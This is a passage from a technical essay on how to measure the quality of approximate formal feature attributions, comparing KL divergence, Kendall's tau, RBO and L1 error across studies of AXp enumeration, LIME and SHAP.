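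The substitute value can also change which algorithm looks better. Suppose one algorithm has infinite values for 10% of decisions and a mean of 0.20 for the rest, while another has infinite values for 30% and a mean of 0.05 for the rest. With 0.5 as the substitute, the reported means are 0.23 and 0.185, so the algorithm that misses features more often looks better. With 1 as the substitute, the means are 0.28 and 0.335, so the order is reversed. The order changes at a substitute of 0.725, where the means are equal. No property of KL favours 0.5 over 1, because the true value is infinite.

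A substitute based on the largest finite value also depends on the set of experiments. In the five-feature example, the approximation in which A dominates has a finite KL of 0.955, so a substitute of 0.5 would rate it as worse than any approximation with a missing feature. Another study using the same rule but with a higher maximum would need a different substitute, and its averages would not be comparable. Within a study, the rule gives 0.5 both to an approximation that contains only one of the six AXps and to one that lacks only AE.

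The median is much less sensitive to the substitute value. Since 0.5 is at least as large as every finite value, the replaced values stay at the top of the order, just as infinite values would. With 75 decisions, the median is the 38th smallest value, so the substitute doesn't affect it if 37 or fewer values are infinite. Yu and colleagues plotted medians as well as means, although their stated reason was that some algorithms finished much earlier than others.

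Reporting $f$ and $m$ separately would avoid the need for a substitute and show whether an algorithm often misses features or distributes importance badly. However, $m$ can be misleading by itself because the set of decisions it covers changes over time. Suppose 25 of 75 decisions have an infinite KL and the other 50 average 0.10. If 20 of the 25 later become finite with a KL of 0.30 each, and nothing else changes, the mean of the finite values rises from 0.10 to 0.16, although no approximation has become worse. The share of infinite values falls from 33% to 7%, so the two figures need to appear together. When comparing algorithms, researchers can also compute $m$ only for decisions where every algorithm has a finite KL.

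The share of infinite values still treats all missing features alike. For each decision, one can instead report the missing features' total exact share and the KL among the features the approximation has found, after rescaling their exact shares. In the example, these figures are 42% and 0.010 after one AXp, 8% and 0.060 after four, and 8% and 0.009 when only AE is missing. The low KL after one AXp is no longer misleading, because the 42% shows how much of the attribution it leaves out.

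## What did the measures show for approximate formal feature attribution?

Yu and colleagues tested approximate FFA in two studies. The first, from 2023, compares the exact result with enumerations stopped early and with the tools LIME and SHAP. The second, from the 2024 satisfiability conference SAT, compares three ways of enumerating AXps. In both, a short run gave a rough approximation that improved with time, but some of the scores are hard to interpret.

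### Ten seconds against four hours

For the first study, Yu and colleagues trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They used 11 tabular datasets with 6 to 15 features and three image tasks: telling a handwritten 1 from a 3, a 1 from a 7, and chest X-rays of pneumonia from normal ones. They explained every test case in the tabular data and 15 images per task, and shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels to make exact FFA feasible. These are the averages for 1 against 3:

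| Attribution | L1 error | Kendall's tau | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.50 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 10.07 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| FFA after 10 seconds | 5.74 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| FFA after 120 seconds | 4.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| FFA after 600 seconds | 3.37 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| FFA after 1,200 seconds | 2.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The full enumeration took almost four hours per image on average and found about 15,800 AXps. Ten seconds is 0.07% of that time, and 1,200 seconds is 8%. Progress slowed quickly, with tau rising by 0.16 between 10 and 120 seconds and by 0.15 over the next 18 minutes. In the other two tasks, where the full enumeration took about two hours, tau reached 0.89 and 0.92 after 1,200 seconds.

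Ties probably lower the earliest tau values. The appendix repeats the experiment with the weighted variant, WFFA. After ten seconds on the pneumonia images, tau is 0.67 for WFFA and 0.58 for FFA, although the L1 errors are almost the same (5.33 and 5.37). After 1,200 seconds both taus are 0.92. The early gap is likely because many pixels have the same count when the list of AXps is short, and the weights in WFFA separate some of them.

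SHAP has a lower RBO than the ten-second run and almost twice the L1 error. Tau alone does not show this difference, since the two scores are 0.48 and 0.49, a gap too small to be meaningful over 15 images.

Some of SHAP's L1 error may come from the scale of its scores. Yu and colleagues took absolute values and normalised them to the range from 0 to 1, but they don't give the formula. If they divided by the largest score, SHAP's top pixel always gets 1, whereas a pixel has an FFA of 1 only if it is in every AXp. In the five-feature example, dividing the exact scores by the largest one produces an L1 error of 1.0 without changing their proportions, while stopping after four AXps produces an error of only 0.83. Rescaling doesn't affect tau or RBO because they compare only the order of the features.

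### Larger images and a moving reference

At the original size of 28 by 28 pixels, full enumeration was out of reach, so the reference was the FFA after two hours. These are the averages after 600 seconds:

| Task, 784 pixels | L1 error | Kendall's tau | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 4.51 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 against 7 | 4.51 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Pneumonia | 4.89 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

L1 error and tau were similar for all three tasks, but RBO was much lower for pneumonia. The order of the most important pixels had not yet settled for that task, which has little effect on tau. After an hour, RBO for pneumonia had risen to 0.83 and tau to 0.87.

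All of these scores measure agreement with a longer run, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the exact FFA. If the shorter results are snapshots of the same run, the two-hour list contains every AXp in them, and agreement must become perfect at two hours even if the two-hour result isn't close to the exact FFA.

We can use the L1 error to estimate how much the scores were still changing. The two-hour FFA is a weighted average of the FFAs for the AXps found in the first and second hours. If each hour produced the same number of AXps, the one-hour error is half the distance between those two FFAs. For pneumonia the one-hour error is 3.10, so the two FFAs would differ by 6.2, which is not far below the ten-second run's error of 8.17. The attribution may therefore have been some way from converging when the reference was taken, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether approximate FFA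 converges quickly in general.

### LIME and SHAP have a different target

LIME and SHAP aren't designed to compute FFA, so their distance from it isn't approximation error. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the two tools' attributions as erroneous.

The paper gives a small example where FFA differs from LIME and SHAP. A model with three trees predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For one person, the trees' outputs add up to −0.4073, and a negative total means "no". This prediction has two AXps, {education, hours} and {education, marital status}. Education is in both, so its FFA is 1, while hours and marital status are each in one and have an FFA of 0.5. The person's family relationship is in neither, so its FFA is 0, but LIME and SHAP both give it some weight.

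Both answers are defensible. Changing the relationship from "not in family" to "own child" moves the total from −0.4073 to −0.8463. This is a large effect on the output, but the total stays below zero, so the decision doesn't change. The change therefore matters for SHAP but not for FFA, and more samples would not make the two agree.

Results for software defects were similar. Yu and colleagues explained logistic regression models that predict whether a code change will introduce a bug. Computing exact FFA took less than a second per case. SHAP's tau with exact FFA was 0.00 on one dataset and −0.13 on the other. Sampling error is unlikely to explain these low values, because Shapley values are easy to compute for the linear score inside such a model if the features are independent.

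FFA's own assumptions also affect the comparison. In one case from a dataset on reoffending, FFA and LIME both give the most weight to the defendant not being Asian, while SHAP gives this feature very little weight. The defendant is also recorded as African American, and an AXp may have to rule out a change in one of these entries while the other stays fixed, even if no one in the data has the resulting combination. This could explain part of the feature's high FFA score.

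Yu and colleagues state the claim more carefully in their conclusion, where they say better approximations are needed "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure of feature attribution". The rows for LIME and SHAP can't show whether FFA is a correct measure.

### Tabular scores and chance

On the 11 tabular datasets, tau ranges from −0.39 to 0.27 for the two tools, and RBO from 0.39 to 0.68. Short rankings get high RBO scores by chance, so these values may not reflect the moderate agreement they suggest. The chance score depends on the persistence $p$, which neither the paper nor its appendix states. The table compares LIME's scores on six of the datasets with the expected RBO of a random order.

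| Dataset | Features | LIME, tau | LIME, RBO | Random order, p = 0.8 | Random order, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorder | 6 | −0.22 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Pima | 8 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Lending | 9 | −0.36 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Australian | 14 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

All 22 tabular RBO scores for LIME and SHAP are better than chance if $p$ was 0.8, but none is clearly better if it was 0.9. Much of the variation between datasets also follows the number of features. Lending has a higher RBO than Australian (0.59 against 0.49), although its tau is far lower (−0.36 against 0.22).

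Some ways of calculating RBO don't fit the reported scores. On the six-feature liver dataset, the average is 0.66 for LIME and 0.67 for SHAP. These averages are too low for extrapolated RBO at $p=0.9$, which is 0.68 even for a completely reversed ranking, and too high for the cut-off sum at the same persistence, which cannot exceed 0.47. The plain average of the agreements doesn't fit either, because it cannot fall below 0.31 for 100 pixels, and LIME scored 0.20 on the small images. If the study used one formula throughout and both rankings covered every feature, the persistence was probably well below 0.9. Alternatively, some rankings may have left features out, such as those with an FFA of zero.

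Ties also limit how high the tabular taus can be. The average number of AXps per case ranged from 1.40 to 33.33 between datasets. Where it was 1.40, at least 60% of the cases must have had a single AXp, so every feature in them has an FFA of 0 or 1. If such an AXp contains four of 12 features, an attribution that ranks those four at the top, without ties, gets a tau-a of 0.48 and a tau-b of 0.70. These are the highest scores possible without ties, because FFA doesn't order the four features or the other eight among themselves.

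### A tau of −0.80

On the 28 by 28 images, LIME's tau is −0.80 for 1 against 3, −0.79 for 1 against 7 and −0.66 for pneumonia. For random orderings of 784 pixels, tau has a standard deviation of 0.024, so these values are far below what chance would produce. LIME's RBO is 0.03 in all three tasks, slightly above the 0.013 expected by chance at $p=0.9$. Taken at face value, LIME ranked the pixels almost backwards overall but did a little better than chance at the very top of the ranking.

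A tau of −0.80 is hard to reach with models this small. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven splits, so 25 trees for each of two classes can test at most 350 pixels. No AXp contains a pixel that the model never tests, so at least 434 pixels have an FFA of exactly 0. These pixels are tied with each other, and the tied pairs make up 31% of all pairs, so tau-a cannot go below −0.69.

The limit for tau-b depends on the ties in LIME's own ranking. If LIME had no ties and ranked every relevant pixel below every irrelevant one, with the relevant pixels in random order, tau-b would be about −0.60 at the lowest. For tau-b to reach −0.80, LIME would also have to reverse the order among the relevant pixels or have many ties.

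Tie-breaking could also explain LIME's tau of −0.80. If both attributions gave zero to much of the background and the software sorted the tied pixels in opposite directions, it would count tens of thousands of meaningless pairs as discordant. This is conjecture, and SHAP's tau of 0.42 on the same images is evidence against a fault that affected every method. The paper doesn't name the tau variant or the rule for ties. Anyone reproducing the figures has to get both from the released code, and until someone does, the −0.80 is poor evidence about LIME.

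### Three ways to enumerate

The second study has a cleaner design because everything it compares is meant to approximate FFA. Yu and colleagues explained 75 decisions made by boosted trees, 15 from each of five datasets. Three of the datasets are the image tasks from the first study, at 10 by 10 pixels. The other two contain short texts. Sarcasm has sarcastic and non-sarcastic news headlines, and Disaster has tweets that do or don't report a real disaster.

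The MARCO algorithm can target either abductive explanations (AXps) or contrastive explanations, and it finds the other kind as it runs. The first study targeted contrastive explanations. With this strategy, MARCO extracts an AXp whenever changing the values of the features in a proposed set cannot alter the decision, so it finds AXps from the first step.

Aiming at AXps has the opposite effect. The algorithm proposes a minimal set that shares a feature with every known contrastive explanation and checks whether fixing that set guarantees the decision. In the five-feature example, the first proposal is the empty set, which does not guarantee the decision, so the algorithm extracts a contrastive explanation, say {B, C, D, E}. It then proposes {B}, which also fails and leads to {A, C, D}. The next proposal, {C}, fails too and leads to {A, B}. The algorithm has now found all three contrastive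 explanations but no AXps. Every later proposal is an AXp, and six more steps complete the list.

Targeting AXps starts slowly because there is no approximate FFA to compare with the exact one until the first AXp is found.

Each step of either strategy produces one new AXp or contrastive explanation, so both strategies need the same number of steps to finish. A step takes longer when more features fall outside the proposed set, because extraction tests those features one at a time. Contrastive explanations were usually smaller than AXps in these models, so targeting them leaves more features to test.

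The third strategy starts with contrastive explanations and switches once to AXps, either when the last 50 AXps are on average at least twice as large as the last 50 contrastive explanations, or when the size of a new contrastive explanation is within one feature of the average for the last 50. The switch came after 107 seconds on average. The table gives the mean time in seconds to reach the exact FFA.

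| Dataset | Aiming at AXps | Aiming at contrastive explanations | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 9,351 | 14,787 | 9,971 |
| 1 against 7 | 2,844 | 7,412 | 2,959 |
| Pneumonia | 1,972 | 8,344 | 2,016 |
| Sarcasm | 670 | 33,391 | 975 |
| Disaster | 1,439 | 32,625 | 1,626 |
| All 75 decisions | 3,255 | 19,312 | 3,510 |

Most of the gap comes from the texts. Aiming at contrastive explanations took 50 times as long as aiming at AXps on Sarcasm, but only 1.6 times as long on the "1 against 3" dataset. A headline had on average about 12,500 AXps and 490 contrastive explanations, so a step took roughly 0.05 seconds when aiming at AXps and 2.6 seconds when aiming at contrastive explanations.

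The average numbers of AXps per image in the two studies are almost identical, so they probably used the same 45 images, which would mean the second study is not an independent replication. In the first study, a 1,200-second (20-minute) run on the pneumonia images reached a tau of 0.92 and an RBO of 0.87. Targeting AXps would have produced the exact FFA in 33 minutes on average, so a better algorithm removes most of the need to approximate for these images.

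### Where RBO and KL divergence disagree

Yu and colleagues plot agreement with exact FFA over time. Averaged over all 75 decisions, the results are similar across the measures. Aiming at contrastive explanations is better at first, aiming at AXps overtakes it after 1% to 2% of the time scale, and switching stays close to whichever is ahead. On KL divergence, switching beats both others almost throughout, which surprised the authors.

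The averages hide a disagreement between measures. The next table shows which strategy was ahead in the early phase.

| Dataset | RBO | KL divergence | Number of AXps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | contrastive | contrastive | contrastive |
| 1 against 7 | contrastive | contrastive | contrastive |
| Pneumonia | contrastive | AXps | AXps, or similar |
| Sarcasm | AXps | AXps | AXps, or similar |
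| Disaster | contrastive | AXps | AXps, or similar |

On Pneumonia and Disaster, starting with contrastive explanations gives better RBO, while targeting abductive explanations (AXps) throughout gives better KL divergence. A small but varied set of AXps may be enough to rank the top few features correctly, which raises RBO, but KL divergence also depends on the less important features.

In all five datasets, the strategy that led early on KL divergence was also finding AXps at least as fast. This may be because the study counts each infinite value as 0.5, so a strategy can lower its average by covering every relevant feature in more of the decisions, and a longer list of AXps helps with that. This explanation is a guess from five datasets, since the study doesn't report how many values were infinite. The pattern fits poorly with the study's emphasis on diversity. If aiming at contrastive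 explanations gives more varied AXps, it should also cover the features sooner, yet it had no early advantage on KL divergence on Pneumonia and Disaster.

The time scale makes the early phase hard to judge. Time is scaled separately for each decision, with 1 marking when the slowest strategy finished. On Sarcasm, 0.02 on this scale is about 670 seconds on average, and the strategy that aims at AXps had typically finished by then. The first minute, which matters most to someone who wants a quick approximation, takes up less than 0.2% of the axis. A plot in seconds might show an early lead for contrastive explanations on the texts too.

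With 15 decisions per dataset, a few hard cases can dominate an average. The number of AXps per pneumonia image, for example, ranged from 21 to 30,996. Both studies could check approximations only where the exact FFA computation finishes, so neither could check them in the cases where people need them.

### What has happened since

Later work has used FFA more as a definition than as something to approximate. Cuartas Granada and colleagues compute it exactly for finite automata. In one example, the automaton accepts a sequence of moves if it leads out of a maze. A rejected path of 13 moves has eight AXps. Move 11 is in five of them and has the highest FFA, 0.625. The last move guarantees rejection by itself, but it is in only one AXp and gets 0.125, the same as two moves that guarantee rejection only in combination with another move. The example illustrates an earlier objection to FFA, that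 it ignores the length of explanations.

The tests compare the speed of enumeration on network traffic rules, randomly generated automata, DNA sequences and mazes. They don't measure how close an unfinished run comes to the exact formal feature attribution. Among runs that finished within ten minutes, targeting abductive explanations took 21.6 seconds on average, and targeting contrastive explanations took 24.0. Starting with the single-character contrastive explanations cut the average for abductive explanations to 19.4 seconds.

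Contrastive explanations generally worked better in the hardest cases, unlike in the study of boosted trees. This fits the account of computational effort above, because the contrastive explanations were larger here, averaging 15 characters against 11 for the other kind. The best strategy seems to depend on the classifier, so the 2024 runtimes aren't a reliable guide to other models.

FFA still needs a model that a logical solver can handle. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, a talk at the 2026 SAT conference, Marques-Silva (2026) reports no visible progress since 2019 in computing ordinary AXps for neural networks. He also points to work that found bugs in publicly available logic-based explainers. An FFA from such an explainer is exact only if the explainer is correct, and none of the measures would reveal an error in the FFA used as the reference.

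Other researchers have since proposed different scores. According to *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), earlier logic-based attributions neglect the sets of features that are not explanations. Marques-Silva mentions FFA as one alternative prompted by the flaws of existing Shapley scores, but he attributes those flaws to the game, which assigns a value to each set of features, and not to Shapley's formula. The newer proposal keeps the formula but bases a set's value on whether fixing those features guarantees the decision.

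If we give a set of features the value 1 when it guarantees the decision and 0 when it doesn't, the Shapley values in the five-feature example are 0.38 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.13 each for C and D, and 0.05 for E. The order is the same as for exact FFA, including the tie, so tau-b is 1. The L1 error against the normalised FFA is 0.20, the same as when the enumeration stops before finding the AXp AD.

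## Which measure suits which use of an approximate attribution?

In the tests of approximate FFA, the enumeration strategy that scored best by RBO differed from the one that scored best by KL divergence on two of the five datasets. Studies of other kinds of attribution have also found that the choice of measure can change which method looks better, or whether there appears to be a problem at all. The choice therefore has to depend on how the attribution will be used.

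### Verdicts that change with the measure

Training data often contain few examples of the class that matters, such as fraudulent payments. Practitioners correct for this by resampling or reweighting the data, which can change the model's SHAP scores. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara ranked six treatments by each of 11 measures and computed Kendall's tau between these rankings. The table shows five of the measures. Top-5 Jaccard similarity compares the two sets of top five features and ignores their order.

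| Tau between rankings of six treatments | Kendall's tau | RBO | Top-5 Jaccard | Cosine | L1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| RBO | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Top-5 Jaccard | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Cosine | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.20 |
| L1 error | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.20 | 1 |

Six treatments form 15 pairs. Kendall's tau and RBO order one of these pairs differently, while RBO and L1 error order seven differently, about as many as two unrelated rankings would. The lowest value among the rank-based measures is 0.47, which Kara counts as close agreement, but a random order of six treatments reaches 0.47 about one time in seven.

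Cosine similarity depends on the sizes of the scores, yet it orders the treatments much as the rank-based measures do, so the measures do not split simply by whether they use order or size. Doubling every score leaves cosine similarity unchanged. Some treatments may stretch or shrink all the scores together, which would raise L1 error but not cosine or rank error. If so, L1 error on normalised shares would agree better with the other measures.

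Resampling can harm a model without much changing the order of its features. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rare class, on a credit dataset with 48 features. SMOTE made the model's probabilities less reliable, but the average SHAP scores with and without it had a Spearman's rank correlation (the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks) of 0.96. The top features' scores also stayed roughly the same size, so this dataset doesn't show the common stretching that could explain Kara's result.

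Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same estimator five times on the same model and inputs. They compared every pair of runs and measured how often the difference exceeded a threshold based on random attributions. On a credit-scoring dataset with ten features, L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) exceeded the threshold in 0% of comparisons, after rounding. Top-3 Jaccard distance exceeded it in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method.

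Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. For rankings, Hwang and colleagues used a Mallows model, which makes an order less likely the more pairs it reverses in a central order. With ten features, the setting behind their threshold reverses only about 3.5 of the 45 pairs on average. For L2 distance, they drew random shares in which even an important feature's score varies by about 40% of its mean. This gave a threshold of about 0.125, which would rarely be exceeded, since attributions from ordinary random sampling differed from a fuller computation by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average. But the instability does not depend on the thresholds, because for one neural network the leading feature differed in 43% of the pairs of runs.

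### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

Attribution can also score training documents instead of input features, by how much each contributed to a language model's output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 such methods. Some use gradients, and others use the model's internal states, text embeddings or word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks each and took 1,000 documents for each combination of model and task.

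For each test document, they compared the methods' full rankings by Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau and RBO, and averaged the results. They also grouped the methods by similarity under each measure and correlated the groupings. Tau's groupings correlated at 0.61 with Spearman's and 0.57 with RBO's. Tau's groupings for different models and tasks correlated with each other at only 0.61, so the three measures were nearly interchangeable for grouping methods.

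Schoenegger and Roth add a test of pairwise predictions. For each test document, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training documents. They fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs, using the difference between one method's scores to predict which document another method ranks higher. The accuracy on the remaining pairs measures how well the first method can substitute for the second. Groupings by this accuracy correlated at only 0.30 with groupings by tau and 0.29 with those by RBO. Some gradient-based methods had negligible rank correlation with a variant that also uses second derivatives, yet accurately predicted which document in a pair it ranked higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

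For a single test document this is hard to accept, because Kendall's tau is itself a count of pairs. The regression has one input and no constant term, so it can do little more than follow the other method's order or reverse it. If tau for the document is $\tau$, the accuracy should be about

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

which is 0.75 for a tau of 0.5 and also for a tau of −0.5. If half of the test documents had a tau of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the average tau would be 0 and the accuracy still 0.75. The gap between the two measures therefore probably means that the sign of the correlation changes from one document, task or model to another. A cheap method with this problem is a poor substitute for an expensive one, because someone would need the expensive scores to know when to reverse the order.

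### One example, several winners

In the five-feature example, the best approximation depends on the use. The table compares six approximations with the exact FFA. Top-2 overlap is the fraction of the exact top two features, A and B, that are also in the approximation's top two, averaged over ways of breaking ties. L1 error is computed on normalised shares, and recall is the fraction of relevant features that the approximation scores above zero.

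| Approximation | Top-2 overlap | Tau-b | L1 error | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one AXp | 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| After four AXps | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Only AE missing | 1 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.8 |
| Only AD missing | 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1 |
| A dominates | 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 1 |
| All features equal | 0.4 | undefined | 0.37 | 1 |

A single AXp is enough for someone who needs only the two most important features. The approximation in which A dominates puts the features in exactly the right order, but it is the worst of the six for someone who needs the sizes of their importance scores. An attribution that gives all features equal importance has perfect recall. The next table shows which measures suit the common uses.

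| Use | Measure | Reason | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a user the top few features | Top-k overlap, or RBO if their order matters | Errors further down don't reach the user | Nearly equal scores lie on either side of the cut |
| Relying on the whole order | Kendall's tau | Every pair counts equally | Most features are irrelevant |
| Using the sizes of the scores | L1 error, with KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence as a second figure | Half the L1 error is the misplaced share of importance | A small but relevant feature disappears |
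| Missing no relevant feature | Recall, with the missing features' exact share | It counts exactly the error to avoid | Noise gives every feature a nonzero score |
| Deciding when to stop | Several measures between successive results | Different properties settle at different times | The scores change slowly but are still far from exact |

### Showing the top few features

Most people who use attributions look at the top of the list. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. For 21 of them, the set of top features mattered most, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen also considered the order within the top features, and 19 considered whether each feature raised or lowered the output.

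Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into four measures for the top $k$ features. Feature agreement is the proportion of these features that the two lists share. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if its score has the same sign in both. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. Sign agreement is useful for approximate Shapley values but not for FFA, whose scores are never negative.

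Rank agreement can be too strict. If an approximation wrongly puts a new feature first and moves the others down one place, the exact and approximate top fives share four features, but none in the same position, so feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0. RBO is a better choice when order matters, since it penalises a small shift less than a complete reshuffle. If the user sees $k$ features, a persistence of $1-1/k$ makes the average stopping depth equal to $k$.

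Because overlap counts only the features above a cutoff, replacing the third of three features with the fourth lowers top-3 Jaccard similarity from 1 to 0.5, even if their scores differ by a thousandth. Hwang and colleagues therefore checked whether the changes they saw affected the top-ranked feature. For one neural network, the leading feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs on two small datasets, so most changes in the top three there came from lower positions. On the credit-scoring dataset, the leading feature stayed first in only 70% of runs.

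A method by Ronald Fagin and colleagues softens the boundary by giving the features outside the top $k$ a rank as well. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, used it to compare four ways of scoring database columns. With $N$ columns, every column outside the top $k$ gets the average of the unused ranks:

$$\ell=\frac{N+k+1}{2}$$

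The distance between two lists is the sum of the differences in rank over all columns. Dividing it by its value for two lists with no top column in common, and subtracting the result from 1, gives a similarity:

$$1-\frac{\sum_i|\sigma_1(i)-\sigma_2(i)|}{2k\ell-k(k+1)}$$

For the five-feature example with $k=2$, $\ell$ is 4 and the denominator is 10. The exact ranks are 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for the rest. After four AXps, B has rank 1 and A and C tie at rank 2.5, so only one of them fits into the top two. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues break ties alphabetically, which selects A and gives a similarity of 0.75. If C had come first in the alphabet, the similarity would have been 0.45. They warn that alphabetical tie-breaking strongly affects the results when a method gives many columns the same maximum score, as one of their four methods did.

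They also treat nearly equal scores as ties. Going down the list, they start a new group only when a score falls below the current group's highest score by more than 1% of the full range. This keeps meaningless differences from affecting the ranks, but the 1% threshold is arbitrary.

The similarity measures different things for short and long lists. With 100 features and $k=10$, reversing the entire top ten lowers it only to 0.95, while replacing the tenth feature by an outsider lowers it to 0.91. It is then close to plain overlap. At the other extreme, if $k$ covers all the features, even a complete reversal scores about 0.5. For a random order of many features, the expected similarity is

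$$x-\frac{x^2}{3},\qquad x=\frac{k}{N}$$

or 0.19 for the top 20% and 0.67 for the whole list. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues report that agreement between most methods grew with $k$ when the model predicted a number. Some of that growth would occur by chance.

### Relying on the whole order

Some uses depend on every position in the ranking, for example when an engineer removes features one by one from the bottom until the model gets worse. Kendall's tau suits this because an error at the bottom lowers it as much as one at the top. Rank-biased overlap is a poor choice because it gives almost no weight to the bottom, where the engineer starts.

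When most features are irrelevant, as in the earlier case where 60 of 100 features scored zero, a second tau should cover only the features whose exact score is above zero.

Users may also care about one particular pair. Sixteen of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed compared specific features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. A tau of 0.8 for the whole list is little evidence that such a pair is in the right order. Krishna and colleagues therefore propose pairwise rank agreement, the proportion of correctly ordered pairs in a set the user chooses. In the five-feature example, after four AXps, pairwise rank agreement is 0 for a user who only wants to compare A with B.

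### Using the sizes of the scores

A statement such as "income mattered twice as much as age" depends on the sizes of the scores. Of the 25 people Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. That objection doesn't apply to an approximate and an exact attribution with the same definition, because their scores are on the same scale.

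Whether to normalise the scores before computing L1 error depends on how people will read them. If a SHAP score of 0.05 means that a feature raised the predicted probability by five percentage points, an approximation that doubles every score is wrong, and normalising would hide that error. If people only compare the features with each other, L1 error on the normalised scores is the better measure.

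Jensen-Shannon divergence, like L1 error, barely changes when a small feature disappears, so reporting it alongside L1 error is useful mainly for readers who want a smooth, finite measure. KL divergence or recall is better for detecting lost features.

### Missing no relevant feature

Recall suits the auditor from the earlier lending example, who must not miss a dependence on the applicant's sex. For early-stopped FFA, recall never falls as the enumeration continues. It gives the rarest feature as much weight as the most common one, so it should appear next to the missing features' exact share of the importance. In the example, omitting E lowers recall by a fifth but removes only a twelfth of the importance.

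Sampled Shapley values need a different rule for when a feature counts as found. Noise gives nearly every feature a nonzero estimate, so recall is close to 1 even if the estimates are poor. Evaluators can count only features whose scores exceed a threshold, but they must also report how many irrelevant features pass, because an approximation could reach perfect recall by giving every feature a high score.

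### Deciding when to stop

Anyone who runs an anytime algorithm has no exact attribution for the decision being explained, so they can only compare the current result with an earlier one. A single measure can give a false signal in this comparison. In the five-feature example, B leads after the second, third and fourth AXp. A rule that stops once the same feature has led three results in a row would stop after the fourth AXp and report B, although A is the most important feature.

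Small changes in the scores are not enough to justify stopping either. When the list already has $k$ AXps, one more changes no score by more than $1/(k+1)$, however many AXps are still missing. Comparing the results after $k$ and $2k$ AXps is better. Between the second and the fourth AXp, the L1 error between the raw scores is 0.5, and D appears for the first time. Both are reasons to continue, even though the leading feature hasn't changed. A sensible stopping rule would require a stable top $k$, a small L1 error and no new features over the latest doubling. Past decisions with known exact attributions can show how strict these limits should be.

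Averages of random samples have the same weakness. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues stopped one of their Shapley estimators when the change from one checkpoint to the next levelled off, but an average changes more slowly as samples accumulate even if it is still inaccurate. On several tasks, this estimator and a second one disagreed after both seemed to have converged. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues attribute this to how the estimators work, but both estimate the same Shapley values, so remaining error or nearly equal scores are more likely explanations.

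Statistical tests can support a stopping rule if they allow for repeated checking. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that sampling until an ordinary test gives a significant result raises the error rate, because each new check is another chance of a false positive. One of their algorithms uses a test that remains valid at every check. When another can't tell two features apart, it discards their samples and draws new ones. The first algorithm has low power. Within its sample budget, it verified the order of the top five features on only one of five datasets, and only at a permitted error rate of 20%. It could verify the set of the top five, without their order, on all five datasets.

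### Checking a cheaper version of a method

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, use several measures together to check a lightweight version of their own method. MCIR scores a feature by the information it provides about the model's output beyond what a few closely related features already provide. If $U$ is this extra information and $J$ is the information in the feature and its neighbours together, the score is

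$$\frac{2U}{U+J}$$

It is 0 for a feature that adds nothing and 1 for a feature whose neighbours provide nothing without it. The lightweight version computes the scores from a fraction of the data and can simplify the model's output.

Sengupta and colleagues compare results from a smaller sample with those from the full data. They use a distance between distributions for the outputs, tau-b for the whole ranking, and top-k Jaccard distance for the most important features. They rescale tau-b so that 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is a complete reversal. They keep the three measures separate because attribution scores depend on how features and outputs vary together, so two samples with identical outputs can still give different scores.

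A deletion test removes or replaces the top-ranked features and records how much the model's performance changes. A deletion curve plots this change against the number of features removed. If the curves for the lightweight and full scores are nearly the same, the lightweight ranking is about as good as the full one for finding features that the model relies on.

Two methods can have similar curves but different attributions, because different columns can carry the same information. In one of Levi-Yosefi and colleagues' comparisons, two methods had a similarity of only 0.68 for the top 20% of columns, yet removing or keeping their chosen columns changed the predictions by almost the same amount. A poor curve doesn't prove that an approximation is poor, either. If a dataset contains two identical features and MCIR treats each as the other's neighbour, both score 0, even if the model relies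 on them. A perfect lightweight version would reproduce those zeros and have the same poor deletion curve as the full version.

### The reference side

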